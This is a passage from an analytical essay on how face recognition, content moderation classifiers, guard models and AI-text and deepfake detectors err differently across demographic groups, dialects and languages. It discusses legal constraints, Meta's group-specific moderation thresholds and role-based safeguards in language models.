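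The EU's Court of Justice has been reluctant to accept accurate generalisations about groups as a reason to treat people differently. In 2011 it struck down an exemption that let insurers charge women and men different premiums, even though insurers had statistics to support the difference. A business that set thresholds by sex would have to explain why its error statistics justified different treatment when the insurers' statistics did not.

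Clusters could also create legal problems in the EU, because a developer's reasons for choosing them could matter there, as in the US. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six metres up in a mostly Roma district, and much lower elsewhere. The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to ethnic origin, even though its rule referred only to a place.

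The table compares the options under these rules. Its entries are predictions, because no court has ruled on using any of the options to correct unequal face matches.

| Option | UK and EU discrimination law | UK and EU data protection law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, known gap left alone | Possible indirect discrimination, which the operator must justify | No race label needed for each decision | Suppliers of high-risk systems must try to reduce the bias |
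| One threshold, set as a worst-group ceiling | Probably lawful | Race labels needed only for testing | Probably compatible |
| Separate thresholds by race | Probably direct discrimination, with positive action as a possible defence | Operator must justify a race label for each decision | Outside policing, guessing race from the face is probably banned |
| Scores normalised by race | Same as separate thresholds | Same as separate thresholds | Same as separate thresholds |
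| Scores corrected by clusters of similar faces | Probably lawful if the clusters predict false matches | Race labels needed only for building and testing | Probably compatible |
| A more accurate algorithm | Lawful, though any remaining gap needs justification | Race labels needed only for building and testing | Compatible |

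## How content moderation classifiers err differently across groups

Websites that filter comments use scores and thresholds much as police watchlists do, and so do companies that screen what people ask a chatbot. When a safety classifier's score for an item reaches the threshold, the operator removes the post, refuses the request or sends the item to a human moderator. The ideas from face recognition carry over as follows:

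| | Face recognition | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system scores | A pair of photographs | One post, request, reply or image |
| What it should flag | Two photographs of one person | Items that break the rules |
| What it should leave alone | Photographs of two people | Items that the rules permit |
| Harm from a false positive | The system mistakes one person for another | Permitted speech disappears, or a chatbot refuses a harmless request |
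| Harm from a miss | The system fails to recognise someone | Abuse stays online, or a harmful request gets through |

A moderation classifier scores each item separately, so the risk of a false positive doesn't grow with the size of a gallery, as it does in a face recognition search. The risk still adds up for people who post often. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who writes 500 harmless comments a year can expect to have about five removed.

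### Three meanings of "group"

A post can involve a group as its writers, its subjects, or the users of its language or dialect. A classifier can fail the same group in more than one of these roles. If it reacts to the word "gay" and little else, it removes harmless posts by gay users who discuss being gay and misses insults against them that avoid the word.

Platforms seldom know a writer's race or sexuality, so researchers mostly study the writer's words and dialect. They often use dialect as a proxy for race, but it is a rough one because many African Americans write in African American English only some of the time or not at all.

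### Words that raise the score

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, gave an early account of how a harmless word can raise a comment's toxicity score. The researchers trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic (rude enough to drive someone out of the discussion) or not toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 10% of the comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, then roughly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The network learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity and gave a high score to "I am a gay man".

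Dixon and colleagues measured the effect by putting 51 identity terms into the same template sentences, half of them toxic. They then added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages that used the worst-affected terms to the training data. The differences between the terms' false positive rates shrank by 29% in total, and the network stayed about as accurate on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help.

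Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, wanted measures that don't depend on one threshold, because different websites set different ones. They started from the AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment outscores a random harmless one. For each identity group they calculated it three times:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means poor separation within the group.
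- **BPSN AUC** compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value means that many thresholds will produce false positives for the group.
- **BNSP AUC** compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. A low value means that many thresholds will produce misses.

The first measure detects poorer separation, and the other two detect scores that have shifted up or down. Both problems also arise in face recognition. Borkan and colleagues used template sentences to apply all three measures to two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service. Jigsaw had built the later version with Dixon's remedy.

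| Word in the sentence | Subgroup AUC, early version | BPSN AUC, early version | BPSN AUC, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The early version of the classifier could tell toxic from harmless sentences about gay people almost perfectly. But it gave them all such high toxicity scores that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence about someone else 57% of the time.

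A shift can also be too small to put comments in the wrong order and still matter at a low threshold. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues compared harmless sentences only with other harmless sentences:

Negative average equality gap = ½ − P(a harmless sentence about others outscores one about the group)

A gap of 0 means no shift, and 0.5 means that the group's harmless sentences always score higher than other harmless sentences. For "queer", the gap rose from 0.28 in the earlier version to 0.38 in the later one, where a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than one without it 88% of the time.

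The classifier had more trouble with real comments than with templates. In short comments about gay people, the early version's scores were shifted relative to other comments. Its scores for toxic and harmless comments also overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them well. The remedy helped with short comments but made little difference when comments of all lengths were measured together.

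Newer software still has this problem. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as moderators, includes a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Two of the three general-purpose models whose results are shown flagged it.

### Dialect and the people who write the labels

Classifiers can err differently across dialects because the labels they are trained on are biased. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled without knowing who wrote them. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely the workers were to label it offensive or abusive.

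Classifiers trained on those labels showed the same tendency. One of them wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. It missed 1.1% of the offensive tweets in African American English and 7.9% of those in English typical of white users. These error rates suggest that scores are shifted upward for tweets in African American English, but only if the labels are right.

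Sap and colleagues then tested the labels by asking new workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55. When the researchers told workers each tweet's likely dialect, the average for the same tweets fell to 0.44.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) also found bias against African American English in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets.

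### Audits of commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services during 2024. The table gives their results on two collections of human-written posts, the first mostly explicit hate speech and the second mostly stereotypes and insinuation.

| Service | False positives, explicit | Misses, explicit | False positives, implicit | Misses, implicit |
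|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five services had fewer false positives and more misses on the implicit posts. These collections probably contain far more borderline posts than an ordinary website, so a live service should wrongly flag a smaller share of posts.

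Some differences between groups were extreme. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 mostly machine-written sentences about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues next swapped identity words for their majority counterparts, keeping the rest of each sentence the same. Words for LGBTQ people raised scores at every service, and "gay" raised them by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than the word "white". The swaps changed scores least at OpenAI's service.

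The researchers also found that identity words pushed harmless posts over the threshold, while hateful posts stayed below it when they used positive words or an unusual name for their target. A classifier that relies on a few telling words can therefore make both kinds of error. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found a similar weakness in guard models, the language models that developers train to screen requests to a chatbot and its replies. These models caught open hatred but often missed stereotypes.

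### Guard models and reclaimed slurs

Guard models can process a whole sentence in context, so they might do better. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation models and four general-purpose ones on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the targeted community judged whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning used with pride or affection within the community.

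The models agreed poorly with the community majority. They scored between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the slur against Black people. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than all but two of the models, and those two did better only after the researchers gave them definitions.

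WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so free-standing posts are an unfair test of it, but the test is realistic if platforms adopt such models for moderation.

Google's ShieldGemma improved when Chance and Chang added a line to its policy allowing reclaimed language. Its average score fell by 0.13 on reclaimed uses and by 0.06 on derogatory ones. The averages moved apart, so Chance and Chang are slightly harsh in calling this a uniform shift that didn't help the model tell the two apart. But they are right that the lower scores also make real abuse easier to miss.

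The community annotators had one advantage over a classifier that sees only the text, because they were told to suppose that the writer belonged to the group. Such a classifier must give two identical posts the same score, even if one is a greeting between friends and the other is an insult. A better algorithm can't fix this, although it can fix many errors in face recognition.

### Guard models, dialects and languages

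*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for image generators by writing the same request in different dialects. A language model rewrote each of 4,616 requests in standard American English into five other dialects. The table shows the results for NSFW-T, an open-source filter, and for OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety of English | Harmless requests flagged, NSFW-T | Harmful requests caught, NSFW-T | Harmful requests caught, OpenAI |
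|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T's errors have different causes in different dialects. If its scores followed normal curves, harmful and harmless requests would be about 1.6 standard deviations apart in both standard and African American English, so the African American English scores have mainly shifted upward. The distance would be only 0.9 in Chicano English, which is worse separation than in standard English, and 2.0 in Jamaican English, which is better. OpenAI's service hardly ever flagged a harmless request in any dialect, but it caught fewer harmful ones in most of them.

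Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the gaps. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard requests until the typos shifted a language model's internal representation of the requests as much as dialect did. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

Training data seems to be a better explanation. When the researchers retrained the same type of classifier on standard English alone, its false positive rates in dialect differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. Replacing 1% of the training examples with dialect cut the difference to about 0.1 points. A language model wrote the dialect in both the training and the test examples, and no native speakers checked it, so text from real speakers would be a harder test.

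Outside English, classifiers are more often criticized for missing harmful content than for flagging harmless content. OpenAI's service caught 31.9% of harmful requests in standard German but only 24.1% in Bavarian. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, missed 42% of harmful prompts in one multilingual collection and 71% in another, although over 95% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. A guard that rarely flags anything will look precise, so *BabelSafe* (2026), another multilingual test, highlights low false positive rates only for models that catch at least half of the harmful items.

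*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that chatbots' own safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the size of the gap depended on the type of harm.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Official records usually settle whether two photographs show the same person, but people have to judge whether a post is hateful, and they bring their own views to that judgement. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

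An error rate measured against such labels is biased too. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 100 of 1,000 harmless posts in some dialect as hateful. A classifier that copied their mistakes would flag those 100, and a test using the same labels would give it a false positive rate of zero. A better classifier that left all 1,000 posts alone would appear to have missed 100 hateful ones. An operator that equalised measured error rates between dialects could therefore choose the worse classifier.

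Disputed labels are common. Two members of Hartmann's team reread a sample of the services' apparent mistakes. Depending on the service, they thought that 2% to 13% of the false positives were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the misses were not, and they were unsure about many others. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), by the developers of a guard model, argues that an English benchmark labels too much harmless content as harmful, which makes guards appear to miss more harmful content than they do. The developers have an interest in this argument because correcting the labels improves their model's results.

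Measured error rates also depend on how the question to annotators is worded. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students whether they would remove web sentences from a language model's training data. The students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that guard models flagged. This figure isn't a false positive rate, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and a person can find a sentence harmful and still want it in the training data.

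Paired tests avoid some of these problems. A tester swaps one identity word or rewrites a request in dialect, then checks whether the classifier's score changes, without having to decide whether the original was hateful. But the change must preserve the meaning, which is impossible with a reclaimed slur whose meaning depends on the speaker.

### When some topics attract more abuse

Groups also differ in how much of the content about them is abusive. In Borkan and colleagues' collection of 1.8 million comments, 8% were toxic, compared with 14% of those mentioning women, 21% of those mentioning transgender people and 28% of those mentioning gay people.

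If a classifier caught 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, whatever the topic, about 58% of all flagged comments would be toxic, compared with 86% of those about gay people. Equal error rates would again make flags less reliable for some groups than for others, as the impossibility results predict.

Calibrating face recognition scores lowers them for groups whose members the algorithm often confuses, but calibration can have the opposite effect in content moderation. When a short comment gives a calibrated classifier little other evidence, the classifier should score it higher if it mentions gay people, because a larger share of such comments are toxic. Dixon and colleagues deliberately weakened that association. This seems right for a system that removes posts, because the people who attack gay users raise the base rate, and those who write harmlessly about being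 gay would have more posts wrongly removed as a result.

Comparing how often a classifier flags each group is therefore not the same as comparing its mistakes. Stranisci and colleagues found large differences in how often three guard models flagged sentences that mentioned different groups:

| Guard model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
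| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Every sentence had already triggered at least one of four simpler filters, which helps explain why the rates are so high. The sentences about transgender people were more likely to contain a word from a list of sexual terms (77%, against 49% for cisgender people), so some of the gap in flagging rates may reflect sexual content rather than the mention of gender identity. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, but 99.3% of those sentences contained a listed sexual term, so that rate may also partly reflect sexual content.

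Base rates can also differ between languages, for example if speakers of one language use a site mainly for political arguments and speakers of another use it for recipes. Many benchmarks hide this difference by making half of their examples harmful. If only 1 post in 100 broke the rules, and a classifier caught 80% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of permitted posts, only 14% of the posts it flagged would actually break the rules.

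## Separate thresholds in content moderation

No face recognition operator is known to set thresholds by race, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has adjusted its automated moderation by group at least twice. In 2020 it stopped automatically deleting some attacks on white people, men and Americans. In October 2023 it reportedly began hiding comments from the Palestinian territories on weaker evidence than it required elsewhere.

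A moderator can have a reason for separate thresholds even when the scores are accurate. Let p be the calibrated probability that a post breaks the rules, M the harm of leaving a violation up, and F the harm of removing a permitted post. Removal is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the best threshold is

t = F / (F + M)

Thresholds should differ by targeted group if missing a post that attacks one group does more harm than missing a post that attacks another. In face recognition, the main argument for separate thresholds is instead that the same score means different things for different groups.

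### Attacks on white people, men and Americans

Facebook's software used to treat "White people are stupid" the same way as an antisemitic slur, according to *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020). Mild insults are common, so they made up most of what the software found. A later Washington Post investigation in the Press Herald cites an internal document from April 2020, in which statements of contempt, inferiority or disgust about white people and men accounted for roughly 90% of the hate speech the company was taking down. Black users also complained that the software deleted their posts about discrimination, because such posts often criticise white people.

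In October 2020, Facebook engineers told colleagues that the company's software would no longer automatically delete contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Facebook still banned these comments, and users could still report them, but the company deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day. The published accounts don't include a numerical threshold, but ending automatic deletion has the same effect as raising the threshold above any score the software can give.

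Facebook's researchers had wanted to go further. In 2019 they asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten rated worst, five attacked Black people, two attacked LGBTQ people, and three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers proposed limiting automatic deletion to direct threats against anyone and attacks on five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. Executives rejected this in February 2020. They thought it protected too few groups, since the software would have stopped deleting attacks on women and Mexicans. A document for one executive also warned that "conservative partners" might object.

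Both sides criticised the result. A critical post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy was titled *Facebook Discriminating Against Whites, Males, Americans in Its "Hate Speech" Policy*. People involved in the project complained that the company had adopted only half-measures, which left minorities more likely to see racist abuse.

Facebook's rule depended on whom a post attacked, so it treated two users of different races who wrote the same sentence alike, and Facebook didn't need to know anyone's race. But it gave white people and men less automatic protection from insults. I think the survey supports judging the severity of each post more than it supports ranking the groups, because a violent comment about white people was among the ten worst. A classifier that scored severity could delete that comment and leave "men are pigs" up.

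The 2020 settings may no longer apply. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus its automated systems on illegal and severe violations, and would require much higher confidence before they removed anything.

### Arabic and Hebrew in 2021

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta's software moderated Arabic more strictly than Hebrew, though apparently nobody planned this. BSR, a consultancy commissioned by Meta, found in its 2022 review that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The effect on Hebrew posts was the same as if Meta had set a threshold too high for any of them to reach.

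Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules, though both errors occurred in both languages. BSR found no sign that anyone at Meta meant to harm a group, and called the result "unintentional bias".

BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. That dialect is less common, and the classifiers learned from the decisions of human reviewers who may not have understood it. Meta also banned praise of listed organisations. Its list draws partly on US terrorism lists and included Hamas, which governed Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely to break the rule by discussing their own politics.

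A count of wrongful removals per user doesn't measure the false positive rate. If Arabic speakers posted more about the conflict than Hebrew speakers, they would have had more posts wrongly removed even with equally accurate software. BSR had no figures for how much of the content in each country broke the rules, so it didn't try to calculate how much Meta should have removed. Its finding about the missing classifier doesn't depend on those figures.

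Access Now, a digital rights group, saw the review as proof that Meta's treatment of Palestinian content was "fundamentally biased". BSR made 21 recommendations, including a working Hebrew classifier and a study of whether to build Arabic classifiers for particular dialects. By June 2025 Meta had carried out 16 of them, according to its final update (Meta, 2025). Since November 2024 its software has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and prioritised sending them to moderators likely to understand it. This uses a group label to choose the reviewer rather than to set the threshold, so it can correct both wrongful removals and missed violations.

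Meta decided not to track how much hateful content targets each protected group, because it had other priorities. Without those figures, it can't tell whether its software misses more antisemitic posts than Islamophobic ones. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reports that Meta also had a system for measuring how well its moderation worked in Arabic but had none for Hebrew.

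### Lower thresholds in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta normally hid a comment if its software was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). Meta made its filters stricter by lowering this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Warren that December repeats the newspaper's figures.

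If the scores were calibrated, the formula for the best threshold shows what these settings imply about the two errors:

| Threshold | Harmless share of comments scoring exactly at the threshold | Implied harm of a miss ÷ harm of wrongly hiding a comment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (normal) | 20% | 0.25 |
| 40% (much of the region) | 60% | 1.5 |
| 25% (Palestinian territories) | 75% | 3 |

A war can justify giving more weight to misses, because a comment that incites violence is more dangerous during a war. It's harder to justify giving a miss twice as much weight for a comment from the Palestinian territories as for one from Lebanon.

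Meta gave a different reason for the lower threshold. The 40% threshold had worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but a spokesperson said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to get the same result there (Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*). On this account, Meta was trying to equalise how much abuse remained visible, which can mean hiding many harmless comments.

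In an invented example, 1% of comments from one place and 4% from another break the rules. In both places, the classifier's scores for violating and permitted comments are normally distributed, with means 2.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 60% of violations in the first place leaves 4 visible for every 1,000 comments written and hides 1.2% of permitted comments. To leave only 4 per 1,000 visible in the second place, the threshold has to catch 90% of violations, which also hides 11% of permitted comments. Because violations are more common in the second place, a permitted comment there is about nine times as likely to be hidden.

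The harm may have been greater if, as BSR suspected, the classifiers were less accurate on Palestinian Arabic. Readers have an interest in seeing less abuse, whoever writes it. But calibrated scores would already be higher on average for comments from a place with more abuse, so a lower threshold penalises harmless commenters there a second time.

By September 2023, Meta had told its Oversight Board that it had a working Hebrew classifier. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta admitted internally soon after the attack that it wasn't using this classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked data. A 40% threshold in Israel would have had little effect on hostile Hebrew comments if no classifier was scoring them.

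Meta had promised to apply its policies equally everywhere, and Muslim employees objected on an internal forum. "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed", one wrote. Meta grouped people by location rather than ethnicity, but in the Palestinian territories the two largely coincide. In the Bulgarian case about electricity meters, the EU's Court of Justice was willing to treat a rule about a district as a rule about the people who lived there. EU law doesn't govern Meta's treatment of commenters in Gaza, but the moral objection is similar.

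Meta also lowered the threshold at which it automatically removed violent and graphic content, this time equally for Israel and Gaza and in every language. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described the change in its December 2023 ruling *Al-Shifa Hospital*. Meta's software had removed a video of dead and injured people, including children, outside a hospital in Gaza. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but it did not accept the removal of graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. By 11 December Meta had still not restored the normal thresholds.

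The hospital video is weak evidence against the lower threshold. Meta rejected the user's appeal automatically because its classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so the software might have removed it at the normal threshold too. The Board's objection would apply at either threshold.

Human Rights Watch publicly asked for examples and documented more than 1,000 cases in which Meta unjustifiably removed or suppressed content about Palestine after the attack. The posts came from over 60 countries and were mostly in English. The cases show that Meta made many mistakes, but not how many the threshold in the Palestinian territories caused. Only Meta could work that out, and Human Rights Watch complained that the company published no error rates for its automated moderation.

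### What platforms must report in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediaries, requires all but the smallest companies to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation each year (Article 15). Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these figures down by official EU language (Article 42).

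Arabic and Hebrew aren't official EU languages, so Meta doesn't have to publish error rates for either, even for users in Paris or Berlin. The law doesn't require separate figures for dialects, so a single figure for German could hide the weaker results that Kim and colleagues found in Bavarian. It also doesn't require error rates by the race or religion of the people who write posts or are attacked in them. The largest platforms must also assess whether their systems discriminate, taking regional and linguistic differences into account, but they can largely choose how.

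The Act doesn't define a single error rate either. One measure that platforms have used is the share of automated removals that they later reverse, usually after an appeal. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts in some language, 2,000 of them wrongly. If a tenth of the wronged users appeal and win, the platform reverses 200 removals and reports an error rate of 2%, although 20% of the removals were mistakes. If speakers of another language appealed half as often, the platform would report 1% for the same software, even if it made just as many mistakes. Comparing the risk to harmless users in different languages requires the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the software removes. If the 2,000 mistakes came from a million harmless posts, that rate would be 0.2%.

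A reversal rate also leaves out violations that the software missed. To estimate those, a platform needs people to review a random sample of the posts that its software left up. The sample must be large where violations are rare, because if 1 post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 30,000 would contain only about 30 violations.

Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect their data in a standard format set by the European Commission. This makes reports easier to compare, but it can't correct for differences in how often users appeal.

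### Thresholds for AI-written text and deepfakes

*Group-adaptive threshold optimization for robust AI-generated text detection* (2025) groups texts by features such as length and writing style and sets a separate detection threshold for each group. It does this because a single threshold wrongly flags short human-written texts as AI-generated more often than long ones. Separate thresholds narrow the gaps in error rates between groups with little loss of overall accuracy.

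*MoSEs* (2025) avoids fixed groups. It describes each text by a list of features C, learns a weight for each feature (β), and compares the detector's score τ with a threshold that depends on the text:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Cβ − τ)))

The threshold is Cβ, the value of τ at which the probability P passes 50%. Adaptive Calibration does much the same for pairs of faces. Neither an operator nor a detector needs information about who wrote the text, although writers from some backgrounds may write in styles that the detector handles badly.

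*READER* (2026) reports that most of the existing detectors it tested were less accurate with a single threshold than with a separate one for each domain (kind of text). This comparison exaggerates the advantage of separate thresholds because the researchers set both the single and the separate thresholds to maximize accuracy on the test set itself, which guarantees that separate thresholds do at least as well as a single one.

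The deepfake study *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* avoided that problem by choosing thresholds on one set of images and testing them on another. It used software to classify faces by sex and seven ethnicities, giving 14 groups, and looked for thresholds that maximized the detector's accuracy on the group where it was lowest. It also tested a separate threshold for each cluster of similar faces, and a small neural network that corrected the detector's score using the face's template. The table gives results for one detector on the kinds of fake in its training data and on a kind that was not.

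| Method | All faces, familiar fakes | Worst group, familiar fakes | All faces, new kind of fake | Worst group, new kind of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 94.9% | 92.9% | 41.4% | 31.2% |
| Threshold for each demographic group | 92.7% | 87.0% | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| Threshold for each cluster | 94.1% | 92.6% | 53.2% | 48.0% |
| Neural network correction | 95.6% | 94.1% | 63.9% | 42.0% |

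On familiar fakes, demographic thresholds made results worse for the people they were meant to help. The worst group's accuracy fell by about six percentage points, and 12 of the 14 groups did worse than before. The gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates across groups grew from 5 to 19 percentage points.

This should hardly be possible on the images used to choose the thresholds, because the method could have kept the original threshold for every group. The thresholds probably overfitted those images, which happens easily with small groups. The method also did not reward making any group more accurate than the worst one, so it could choose poor thresholds for the other groups.

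Separate thresholds raised the worst group's accuracy on the new kind of fake, and setting them by cluster helped more than setting them by demographic group. But the best accuracy for that group was 48%, which is worse than tossing a coin. With a second, smaller detector, both kinds of threshold raised the worst group's accuracy on new fakes but lowered overall accuracy. The neural network raised both the worst group's accuracy and overall accuracy, on familiar and new fakes, with each detector, so an operator that can run it has little reason to prefer thresholds.

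### Filters that depend on the user's role

Companies that sell language models also vary their safeguards by user. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable and Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. A verified laboratory can therefore get answers that the public can't, though Anthropic doesn't describe the difference as a numerical threshold.

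The alternative is a single setting for everyone, which is difficult to find. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic changed an earlier version, Fable 5, in August 2026 so that it blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, to reduce false positives. It still blocked dual-use work, such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Loosening the setting further for everyone would have helped legitimate virologists, but also malicious users.

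A single standard of risk can justify treating a virologist differently from a member of the public. Suppose that answering a malicious request does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing an honest one. The filter should then refuse a request when the chance of malice is above about 0.1%. If 1 in 100 members of the public who ask a certain question mean harm, but only 1 in 10,000 people at verified laboratories who ask it do, the filter should refuse the public and answer the people at the laboratories.

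The same reasoning could support stricter filters for a nationality or a race if its members were more often malicious, and most people would call that profiling. Verification differs because it provides evidence about the individual applicant, whereas race supports at most a generalisation. An applicant's work also affects how much good an answer will do. And a researcher can apply for a different setting, while a commenter in the Palestinian territories had no way to regain the 80% threshold.

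Discrimination law reflects part of this difference, since being a virologist isn't a protected characteristic. A verification programme could still discriminate indirectly. If it relied on well-known institutions, it could turn away honest scientists from poorer countries more often, and a programme open only to organisations leaves out people who work alone. The company can check for this by comparing how often it rejects qualified applicants from different groups.

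Role-based settings also change who is harmed by errors. A looser filter for verified researchers wrongly refuses them less often, but strangers may suffer if it misses a malicious request. It also gives attackers a strong reason to steal a verified account or get a job at a verified laboratory, much as an impostor might look for a passport with a lower threshold. The company can watch for requests that don't fit a laboratory's stated work, but it then has to monitor honest researchers more closely.
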